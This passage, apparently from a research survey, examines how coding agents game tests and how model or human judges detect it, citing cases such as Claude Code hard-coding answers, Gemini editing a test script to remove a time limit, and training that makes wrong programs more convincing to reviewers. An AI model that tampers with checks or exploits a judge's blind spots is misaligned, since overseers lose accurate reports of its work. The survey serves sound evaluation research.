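Some gaming leaves no gap between visible and hidden test results. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three programs, and two of them failed even the visible tests. Gemini changed the script that runs the tests, removing its time limit, but the program it submitted was correct and passed the original tests too. Only a record of file changes can show that tampering.

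### Shortcuts that pass both suites

Three of Claude Code's heuristics also passed the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor selection of tests in LiveCodeBench. Because they chose the hidden tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, any weakness in the collection was likely to affect both. If nearly all the large inputs have the answer 0, a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will probably pass both suites.

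A random split catches memorised answers well, because the hidden inputs weren't available to memorise. Catching a heuristic that exploits a pattern in the whole collection requires hidden tests that differ more from the visible ones. *SpecBench* uses such tests, but they also fail many honest programs that can't combine features. Experimenters can't avoid both problems just by choosing how to divide the tests.

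More thorough tests do help. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) audited 453 kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. All of them ran faster than a reference version and passed a hidden correctness test with four distributions of inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the code independently, and the audit confirmed six hacks, or 1.3%. That share is small, but both models read the code without running it and could have missed the same trick.

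In an experiment on judging code, a shortcut that passes every test gets the label "correct". On the unambiguous problems, 64 of Claude Code's programs passed all tests, including the three heuristics. A judge who correctly rejected those three and accepted the other 61 would have a measured false rejection rate of nearly 5%.

### Using a model to read the code

In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, models were better than held-out tests at finding gaming. Several models read the problem and final code for 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and an updated Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the comparison, missed four gamed programs. The held-out tests added so little that the researchers dropped them from later runs, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers still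 suggest using held-out tests as a cheap first filter in large studies.

This is encouraging, but there were only 12 confirmed cases of gaming. Four of the hard-coded programs in the table came from Codex and Claude Code, so the perfect scores on unambiguous problems are based on about four positive examples. The human reviewers also focused on programs that at least one method had flagged. A gamed program that every method overlooked would probably count as legitimate, and nobody would record the miss.

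Zhong and colleagues avoided that problem because any pass on one of their impossible tasks counts as a violation, whether or not a model notices it. They collected 193 passing runs on contest problems and 2,371 on repository tasks, then asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of the contest cases. On repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The prompt told them to answer "cheating" when unsure, so reluctance to accuse is unlikely to explain the low rates.

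The difference between contest and repository tasks appears within one study that used the same prompt for both, so the kind of task probably matters a great deal. A contest problem usually has a full specification and a solution in one file. A repository patch often addresses a vague issue and may depend on code in many other files, so strange behavior in it can have an innocent explanation that is hard to rule out.

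The two experiments also gave the models different evidence. Gabor and colleagues provided only the problem and the final code, which hid any edits to the tests. Zhong and colleagues provided the whole transcript, including the writer's explanations. A transcript can expose tampering but can also contain a persuasive excuse, such as the appeal to backward compatibility that fooled Claude Opus 4.

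Finally, the labels had different meanings. Some passes on impossible tasks may have been misunderstandings, not deliberate gaming. A model that called such a run legitimate would have been counted as wrong even though it was in a sense right. The true detection rate for deliberate gaming on repository tasks could therefore be higher than 42% to 65%, but it would reach the contest rate only if many of the passes were misunderstandings.

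The hardest comparison is between gaming and honest failures that produce a similar gap, and none of these results isolates it. Kezendirane tested it on the order-matching task, using 60 runs by an agent built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Fourteen runs contained an attempt to manipulate the score, and 35 were honest failures. With one prompt, a second copy of Llama caught 4 of the 14 attempts and raised no false alarms. With another, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure.

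A standard summary of such results is the probability that a model gives a random gamed run a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing would give 0.5. When the honest runs were failures with inflated scores, the probability was 0.64 for Llama with its main prompt and 0.80 for Gemini. The 95% interval for Gemini is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93, because there were only 14 attempts.

Both models did badly with a trick that the prompt did not mention. In 25 scripted runs, the agent added extra orders that weren't part of the task and completed them, which raised the share of completed orders. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it, even when its instructions defined manipulation by the effect on the score. Llama flagged all 25 runs, but its explanations cited things the agent had not done. A simple program that checked for the two known tricks had caught all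 14 earlier attempts, but it missed this one every time. A good detection rate for familiar forms of gaming is therefore weak evidence of how well new ones will be detected.

### Which programs to count

A gaming rate also depends on its denominator. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to combine given numbers into a target in an arithmetic game. The models could edit both the problem and the test that checked the answer. The original test checks everything the task requires, so an honest wrong answer can't pass, and a pass without a correct answer proves gaming.

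Ordinary programming tests are not complete in this way, so Khalifa and colleagues needed another method when they tested whether the gaming carried over. They gave the models short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden. GPT-5-nano then read each program alongside both sets of tests and looked for evidence of gaming.

Two of their examples show why the gap was not enough. Both functions pass the visible tests and fail in general, but only the first is gamed. The first had to find the largest number below *n* that divides *n*. Both visible tests expected 1, so the model returned 1 for every input and wrote in a comment that it was doing this to make the test pass. The second, from a set of LeetCode problems, had to calculate how long a character stays poisoned after a series of attacks. It handled overlapping attacks incorrectly,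 but the visible tests contained no overlaps.

GPT-5-nano's verdicts were decent but noisy. Their agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models and benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Khalifa and colleagues calculate the gaming rate by dividing the number of confirmed gamed programs by the number that pass the visible tests. They do this because a model too weak to pass anything would otherwise have a rate of 0% and look honest. By this measure, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards.

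An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose two writers each produce 100 programs.

| Writer | Programs that pass the visible tests | Gamed programs among them | Share of all programs | Share of visible passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 8 | 8% | 10% |
| Weak | 20 | 8 | 8% | 40% |

The writers game equally often, but a pass from the weak writer is four times as likely to be gamed because fewer of its programs pass. The gaming rate therefore depends on whether the denominator is all programs or only those that passed, which made it hard for Gabor and colleagues to compare their results with Anthropic's. In their data, 4.2% of all Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, or 8.7% of those that passed the visible tests. Anthropic had published a figure of 5% for a similar measure, but Gabor and colleagues couldn't tell which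 denominator it used.

Counting only visible passes also leaves out failed attempts to game the tests. Jiang and colleagues let Qwen3-8B edit the tests, and their released data from that experiment contain 13,481 runs with a shortcut. Only 627 of those passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. A study of how often models try to game tests should count every attempt and divide by the total number of runs.

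In an experiment on judging code, the right denominator for the share of gamed programs depends on which programs reach the judge. If the experimenters discard every program that fails the visible tests, as a software team might before asking for a review, the right denominator is the number of programs that pass them. For the weak writer in the table, two in five of those programs would be gamed, even though only 8% of all the programs it wrote were successful cheats.

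## What changes when the judge sees the tests or their results?

Experimenters also choose what to show the judge besides the program, and that choice determines which skill they measure. The table shows five options, all using the leap-year function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 and so wrongly returns "yes" for 1900.

| What the judge gets | What it takes to reject the program | Skill that the experiment measures |
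|---|---|---|
| The task and the code | Remember the century rule and notice that the code lacks it | Understanding the task and following code by eye |
| The writer's account and test output as well | Realize that passing on 2024 and 2023 doesn't settle what happens in 1900 | Weighing claims from the party under review |
| Tests to read, without their results | Work out that the code returns "yes" for 1900, where the test expects "no" | Predicting what code does with a given input |
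| Results of the tests that set the label | Read that the test for 1900 failed | Using decisive evidence |
| Tools for writing and running tests | Think of trying 1900 and know the right answer | Finding defects |

Some systems combine several kinds of evidence. The automatic judge in *SWE-Cycle* (2026) reads the code, runs tests that it has compared with the official ones, and studies the raw logs. This design suits a grader meant to produce labels, but it can't show how well the judge would do without the official tests.

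### Judging from the code alone

A judge with only the task and the code has to work out what the program does without running it. Jin and Chen tested five models this way on short Python functions, using three prompts. With the shortest, the models only had to answer yes or no. With a longer one they also had to explain the answer, and with the longest they had to correct the code as well whenever they answered no. The table gives false rejection rates on two of their three benchmarks.

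| Judge | HumanEval, shortest prompt | HumanEval, longest prompt | MBPP, shortest prompt | MBPP, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

The longest prompt raised the false rejection rate for every model, though not always by much. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it raised GPT-4o's rate from 26% to 59% but lowered Mistral's from 36% to 31%.

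Longer prompts nearly eliminated GPT-4o's false acceptances, which were already rare. On MBPP with the shortest prompt, it accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones, an increase of 267.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed the logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would expose the fault. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation matched the kind of bug only 59% of the time.

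Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the code to refute unfounded complaints about it. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection. The filter cut the average false rejection rate on MBPP from 69% to 29%, with a small rise in false acceptance. But it relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code wouldn't have.

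Newer judges made the opposite mistake on real repositories and accepted many failed patches. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three models an issue and a patch from SWE-bench Verified, without tests or any way to run the code. The patches came from 35 public submissions that used the same simple coding agent, mostly with different models. For the median submission, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Their false rejection rates were only 10%, 13% and 22%, respectively.

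The kind of code may explain the reversal. A HumanEval function is shown in full, and a suspicious reader can usually find something in it to question. A patch contains only the lines that change, so nothing in it shows that a piece is missing. Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine incomplete Django patches in one of Guo and colleagues' sets when it saw only the patch. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that the decisive facts about a patch may appear only when somebody runs it. But the two studies also used different judges and prompts, so their results don't show that model judges are generally too strict or too lenient.

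How often a judge accepts failed patches also depends on who wrote them. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the failed patches from one submission and 69% from another. When Li compared submissions on the same tasks, judges were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from the stronger half of the submissions. An experiment with weak writers could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same judge would accept a strong writer's mistakes.

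Irrelevant details in the prompt can shift verdicts too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and added cues that had no bearing on quality. When the two pieces were test programs, a distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63%.

### Adding the writer's own account

Coding agents often finish with a summary of what they did, and a confident summary might persuade a judge to accept bad work. Li tested this in a randomized experiment with 2,100 agent-task pairs. Each judge rated the patch alone, with the agent's final message, and with a message the same agent wrote for a different task.

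The real message changed the false acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the judge. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the confidence intervals include increases of up to 3.5 points. A short message therefore seems to do little harm on average. The experiment didn't test longer exchanges in which the writer argues for its code.

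Giving reviewers the full record of the agent's work, which also includes its commands and test output, didn't help much either. None of Guo and colleagues' six reviewers achieved its best balance between catching defects and accepting correct patches when given the full record. With that record, Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B caught only 17% of incomplete patches.

The Django patch that wrongly accepts the integer 1 shows how misleading such a record can be. GPT-5.4 added a test for that value, so running the test would have exposed the bug. But its attempts to run the test failed, in part because the test runner found nothing to run, and GPT-5.4 submitted the patch anyway. A judge who noticed the new test could easily assume it had passed.

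Even when the writer's tests run, they may miss cases the writer overlooked. A writer who forgets that most century years aren't leap years probably won't test 1900. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (2026) argues more generally that the evidence used to check an answer must be independent of that answer. Otherwise, the checker just rereads the answer and agrees with it.

### Reading the tests without their results

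A judge who can read the official tests no longer has to think of the right test cases, but still has to predict what the code will do. Li used GPT-5.5 in roughly this way to check a sample of 489 labels. The model read the issue, the developers' fix, the test changes and the patch, but not the test results or the other judges' verdicts.

GPT-5.5 disputed the label in 4 of the 139 cases where all three original judges had agreed with it. It also disputed 41 of 175 failure labels where most judges had accepted the code, and 86 of 175 pass labels where most judges had rejected it.

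These disputes are hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 may have misjudged what the code does, or it may have understood the code correctly and disagreed with the tests. In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, it reported that the tests required something more specific than the issue did. An experiment that lets the judge read the tests should therefore ask separately whether the patch will pass and whether the tests are fair, since running the tests answers only the first question.

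### Reading the results that set the label

Guo and colleagues measured how much official test results help reviewers by giving the same reviewers different evidence. They collected 411 runs by coding agents. To label each one, they removed any tests that the agent had added and ran the official tests.

Two groups of runs, 154 by GPT-5.4 and 59 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, contain both correct and defective patches. The other 198 runs, by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, ended in either a correct patch or no change. Of the 101 defective runs in the main GPT-5.4 group, 76 left out something the task required, 9 broke existing behavior and 16 changed nothing.

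The researchers used 32 of the 154 runs, all from Django, to choose how to present the evidence. They then fixed their choices and evaluated the reviewers on the other 122 runs, of which 90 were defective and 32 correct. This kept them from choosing whichever format happened to score best on the evaluation runs.

Six models acted as reviewers and voted five times on each run. They could accept the patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", and the majority decided. A reviewer that missed a defect had therefore not always accepted the patch.

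In one condition, the reviewer got organized but unchecked notes containing the changed code, the task's requirements and automatic warnings about possible problems. In the other, it got the official test results. Some reviewers also saw the unchecked warnings in this second condition, depending on which format had worked better for them on the design set.

| Reviewer | Defects caught, unchecked notes | False rejection, unchecked notes | Defects caught, official results | False rejection, official results |
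|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, the reviewers differed mainly in how readily they rejected patches, whether correct or defective. GPT-OSS 120B was best at telling the two apart, but it was only 10 percentage points more likely to reject a defective patch than a correct one. Llama rejected correct patches slightly more often than defective ones. With official test results, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1 classified all 122 runs correctly.

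Accurate notes can help reviewers catch many more defects. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues deleted one branch from each of 15 correct fixes and told the reviewer what was missing. Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 53% to 100%. But all 15 patches were defective, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. On real runs, the automatic warnings appeared on good patches too.

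The perfect scores with official test results are an upper bound because the labels come from those results. A two-line script could get the same scores by copying the answer without looking at the patch, so the scores show that the reviewer can use decisive evidence but not that it can find a defect.

The upper bound still helps show why a judge fails. If the errors disappear when the judge can see the results, it probably lacked evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports a similar comparison. A judge that couldn't see the measure of success accepted 40% of changes that made things worse. It made no such errors on another task, where it could check every requirement in the work itself. Because the tasks differed, access to information may not fully explain the result.

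Some reviewers got the answer wrong even when given the official test results. Qwen-2.5 72B rejected 47% of the correct patches. In a follow-up on all 154 runs, Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its wrong rejections. In 173 of them, the explanation contradicted the evidence it cited. In one, Qwen wrote that the tests had failed but quoted two lines showing that they had passed. It had treated the writer's own failed attempts to run tests as decisive. Explicit instructions to rely on the official results didn't solve the problem.

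Llama 3.1 8B made a similar mistake with a correct patch to a PHP tool. It voted to reject the patch all five times, and in one vote it changed "passed" to "failed" when quoting a line. The issue described the original bug in detail, and Llama apparently confused that description with the test results. Across the 61 correct patches in the two groups without defective patches, seeing the official results raised the number Llama accepted from 12 to 49. GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1 accepted all 61. When the results settle the question, having a script apply them is safer than asking a small model to read them.

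### Replacing the official tests

A reviewer of new code has no official test results, so Guo and colleagues tried generated tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the issue and the patch and wrote a test. The researchers kept the test only if it failed on the unpatched code because the requested behavior was missing, not because of a setup problem.

In one Django task, the default permissions for uploaded files were inconsistent. Gemini's test expected permissions of 644, but the unpatched code produced 600, so the test failed and therefore qualified. It then passed on the patch, which the official tests also accepted.

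The full procedure first rejected empty submissions and patches that introduced certain errors a program can find without running the code, such as using an undefined name. It then ran the generated test, accepting the patch if the test passed and rejecting it if the test failed. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed the remaining cases.

Rejecting a patch that still failed its generated test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. About 70% of the non-empty patches in the evaluation runs were defective anyway, so a failure was modest evidence of a defect and a pass was almost no evidence of correctness. The two percentages also come from only around 20 patches, because the stages before Llama settled 36 runs and about 15 of those were probably empty submissions.

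A pass is weak evidence that a patch is correct, because a test can qualify without covering the whole task. Suppose the original leap-year function returns "no" for every year. A test for 2024 fails on that function and passes on "divisible by 4", so it qualifies, but it doesn't check 1900, which the "divisible by 4" rule gets wrong. Guo and colleagues found a real case in Django, where a patch passed the generated test and failed the official ones. They also found a generated test so strict that the developers' own fix failed it.

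Overall, the procedure caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the correct patches. Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections, so the generated tests were not the main cause. On almost the same runs, Llama with unchecked notes had caught 70% of defects and rejected 75% of correct patches, so all the added checks together improved the results only modestly.

A reviewer that can run its own checks won't necessarily do so. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools for reading, searching and running code on 40 of the evaluation runs. It reached a verdict on 55% of them, and 36% of those verdicts were wrong. It used fewer than one tool command per run on average, so the result is weak evidence about the value of testing. The Claude 5.5 reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment were more thorough, and 216 of their 232 rejections included a demonstration, such as an input with its output or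 a command with its result.

### Finding a failing input

A demonstration also lets experimenters check whether the judge found a defect or only suspected one. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiment around this check. The judge gets a programming-contest problem and a program. It can write and run its own tests but can't see the official tests or a reference solution. If it rejects the program for anything other than a failure to compile, it must supply an input that it expects to break the program. A separate system then checks that the input is legal and that the program fails on it.

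Tools can lower a judge's rejection rate on faulty programs while helping it find more counterexamples. On a set of 479 faulty programs, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 87% without tools but found a working counterexample for only 17%. With tools, it rejected 72% and found a counterexample for 41%. If only the verdicts were scored, tools would seem to have made the judge worse. But every program in the set was faulty, so a judge could score well just by being quick to reject.

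Across all the faulty programs in the study, the same model found counterexamples for 16% without tools, 41% with tools and 63% after training for the task. Claude Opus 4.8 found them for 76% without tools, so a strong model can find by reasoning alone many of the counterexamples that a weaker model needs tools to find.

A valid counterexample proves that a program is wrong even if the official tests missed the error, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is right. Deng and colleagues include 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests but later failed on an input somebody found.

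A judge can abandon a correct verdict even when it has access to good evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools and the full record of an agent's work, then repeated each evaluation with a note claiming that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note offered no evidence, yet it reversed up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

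In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then failed the run anyway. A model classified the reversals by comparing the runs with and without the note, so the exact shares are uncertain. Reversals were less frequent on SWE-bench Verified, where the judge could run tests, than on file-management tasks.

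In experiments on critique and debate, the judge also sees another party's opinion, which may be wrong. To find out whether the opinion improves judgment, experimenters can record the judge's verdict before and after the judge reads it, then count how many verdicts change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

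## What happens when code is selected or trained to satisfy the judge?

The judges described so far have mostly reviewed programs that were not selected or written to get a high rating from them. In practice, a team may ask a model for many programs and keep the one a judge rates highest, or train the model with the judge's verdicts as rewards. Among wrong programs, both practices favor those whose errors the judge tends to miss, so a judge that is accurate on ordinary programs can do badly on the programs these practices produce.

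### How approval concentrates mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. A writer produces 1,000 programs for each of three invented tasks, and the team keeps every program the judge accepts.

| Task | Correct programs written | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| Hard | 100 | 90 | 47% |
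| Very hard | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. On the very hard task, most accepted programs are wrong because so few of the candidates are correct. A second review by the same judge would add little, since that judge has already missed the errors.

Training can also raise the 10% false acceptance rate itself, even if the judge doesn't change. A writer rewarded for every accepted program may learn to replace mistakes the judge catches with ones it misses.

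Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for how far a judge's approval can drift from the truth:

approval rate − true accuracy = (share of wrong answers × false acceptance rate) − (share of correct answers × false rejection rate)

A judge can overrate a writer by at most the share of the writer's answers that are wrong. The limit is 10 percentage points for a writer that is right 90% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

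Zhou came close to that limit with school math problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered the problems, judged its own answers and then trained on the verdicts. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by having the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and its approval rate ended only about 9 points too high.

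### Human judges and the two simplest tests

Wen and colleagues provided the first evidence of this effect with people judging code. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate correct solutions to APPS problems. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing each problem's two simplest tests, defined as the two that the most programs from the original model passed.

This reward was a good stand-in for human approval. Its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two judges (0.63). The full suite, which set the label, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

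The ten judges reviewed programs from before and after this training without knowing which were which, and no judge saw the same problem twice. They had up to ten minutes to read and test each program, then chose one of five confidence levels. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance. Judges earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident mistake.

After training, the judges' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of programs that passed the full suite barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false acceptance rate from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on problems the writer got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. Their sampling plan implies about 100 such problems, which would mean the judges wrongly accepted roughly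 18 more programs after training.

The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the original model's. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But those tests were less useful. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full suite, and its error was easy to find.

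The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and they contained fewer of the errors that judges looked for first. In one problem, a cashier who starts with no money sells 25-ruble tickets to people carrying bills of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program must decide whether everyone can get change. The original model's program looked at the previous two customers without checking that there were two, an error that a judge easily spotted. The trained model's program included the check, which improved the code but also removed the clue that it was wrong. The program still got the problem wrong, but it passed all five tests that a judge wrote.

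The judges' tests were hidden from the writer during training, but they were predictable. A writer that learns to pass simple tests will probably also pass simple tests it has never seen.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the writer with a reward for passing the full suite, then had judges review its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the two-test reward. The judges also became more confident and better calibrated. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the two-test reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

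The experiment was small, with one 7-billion-parameter model as the writer and ten human judges. The researchers started with 20 judges and removed those who cheated or were careless. Nine of the remaining ten had higher error rates after the writer's training, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found problems in the code behind the study. The training setup cut off the end of about a third of the programming prompts because they were too long, so the writer sometimes had to solve a problem without its full description. The setup also limited programs to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which may have encouraged denser code that would be harder for people to read.

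Most of Chandna and colleagues' criticism concerns the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The setup cut off so much of the story that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. When they used the full stories, a newer model and revised prompts, training raised accuracy to over 70% and the problem disappeared. They did not rerun the programming half or any of the human judging. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the programming result.

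The version trained on the full suite also suggests that the limits weren't the main cause. If that version had the same limits, they can't explain why the two-test reward led to so many more false acceptances. In a reply in a longer version of the critique, members of the original team argue that cutting off long inputs is common in training and that they meant the rewards to be flawed. But such cuts are a poor model of how a well-run company would train a coding model, so the size of the effect may be different in practice.

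### Weak tests don't always make a writer worse

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found a much milder result with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. One version trained on 250 short Python tasks and was rewarded for passing about three original tests per task. The other got its reward from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang chose the main comparison in advance and scored both versions on new tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

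After 400 training steps, the version trained on the larger suites led by only 0.2 percentage points, and a lead of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. In the version trained on the weak tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suites, and that share did not grow. In an audit of all 2,821 such programs, 48% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as defective tests or time limits.

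Untrained models often made the same mistakes on the tasks Zhang checked. The weak tests kept rewarding these mistakes, but the writer didn't learn to make them more often. Two other small models, trained for longer (800 steps), showed no sign of an increase either.

The contrast with Wen and colleagues' result could come from the tests, the tasks or the models. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose the two easiest tests, and their contest problems left more room for error. Zhang also had no human judges review the programs during training, so the wrong programs could have become more convincing without becoming more common.

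### Choosing the best of sixteen

This problem can arise without training the writer. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N programs and a judge picks one. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems and then judge them, without seeing the tests at either stage.

With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When the judge picked its favorite of 16 programs for each problem, it approved 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed. The gap between approval and true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. An experimenter who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that selection nearly doubled the share of correct programs.

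The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B underrated the selected programs by 11 points with strict instructions and overrated them by 72 points with lenient ones, though it chose from the same programs both times.

### The bug that the judge praised

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a more realistic search that combined tests with a judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small Python task, and the search used the two best to prompt the next eight. After 12 rounds, the search had produced 96 programs. Half of each program's score was its pass rate on tests visible to the search, and the other half came from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the code using DeepEval, a widely used evaluation package. A second test suite was hidden from both models and the search.

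Gozel counted how many programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden suite. A program that passed all the visible tests needed only 0.6 from the judge to reach 0.8.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals, such as 1–2 and 2–3, which share the point 2. A correct program sorts the intervals and merges two neighbors if the second starts no later than the first ends. The winning program also merged them if the second started up to one unit after the first ended.

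| Intervals | Correct rule | Rule with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | Merge into 1–3 | Merge into 1–3 |
| 1–2 and 4–5 | Keep separate | Keep separate |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | Keep separate | Merge into 1–4 |

With whole numbers, the two rules disagree only when one interval starts exactly one after another ends. The visible suite tested touching intervals with the input in the first row, and none of its inputs resembled the one in the last row. So the correct program and the buggy one both passed every visible test, and no amount of searching on those tests could have separated them.

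The judge was the only remaining check, and it gave the buggy program a perfect score. It quoted the faulty condition, noted that this would merge 1–2 with 3–4, and wrote that the program "correctly handles touching intervals". The mistake is understandable, because merging would make sense if the intervals were ranges of whole days, where the 1st–2nd and the 3rd–4th cover four days in a row.

In the first run, 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden suite. In a second run, 93 did. On a duration-parsing task, the counts were 37 and 41, but both searches recovered and ended with correct programs. The writer solved the other two tasks from the start, so there were no errors for the judge to miss.

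Gozel describes the interval result as gaming by the search, but it may have taken little searching to produce. Only three programs in the second run were not counted as wrong, so at least five of the first eight must have been wrong before any selection. The writer and the judge seem to have made the same mistake, which selection did not correct. A run that selected programs at random would have shown how much the judge's preference contributed to the result.

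### Reachable hidden tests

Gozel calls a hidden test reachable if some known wrong program passes every visible test but fails that one. Hidden tests exposed the interval bug because at least one of them was reachable.

In the leap-year example, the hidden test for 1900 is reachable because the "divisible by 4" rule passes the visible tests for 2024 and 2023 but fails this one. A hidden test that repeated 2024 would be unreachable, since a program that passes the visible test would also pass the repeat. Adding ten such repeats would not help the hidden suite find more errors.

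Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs to check the hidden suites, and 15 failed as intended. Of the 13 hidden tests across the four tasks, 12 were reachable. The exception was meant to catch interval programs that reorder the caller's list, but the list it used was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing.

A hidden test must be reachable, but that isn't enough. A hidden test for 2028 would be reachable because a lookup table that answers "no" for unlisted years fails it, yet it wouldn't catch a program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. A reachable test can also be unfair. One of Gozel's duration tests required a particular error for certain kinds of invalid input, a requirement that wasn't in the task description. Removing that test and the faulty interval test didn't change how many programs Gozel counted as overrated. Still, experimenters should check both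 that a hidden test can catch a wrong program and that the task description justifies what the test requires.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a way to stop judges from being swayed by the proposed answer. The judge must write its own answer before comparing the two, and it accepts the proposed answer only if they match. Gozel calls this commit-first judging.

Telling the judge to solve the problem is not enough. On math answers from the self-trained model, Qwen3-4B had a false acceptance rate of 71.9% when instructed to work out the solution itself and reject if unsure. The rate fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. The proposed answer was visible in both conditions.

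A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at about 7%. A false acceptance rate of 71.9% means that the judge based its "own" solution on the answer it had been shown.

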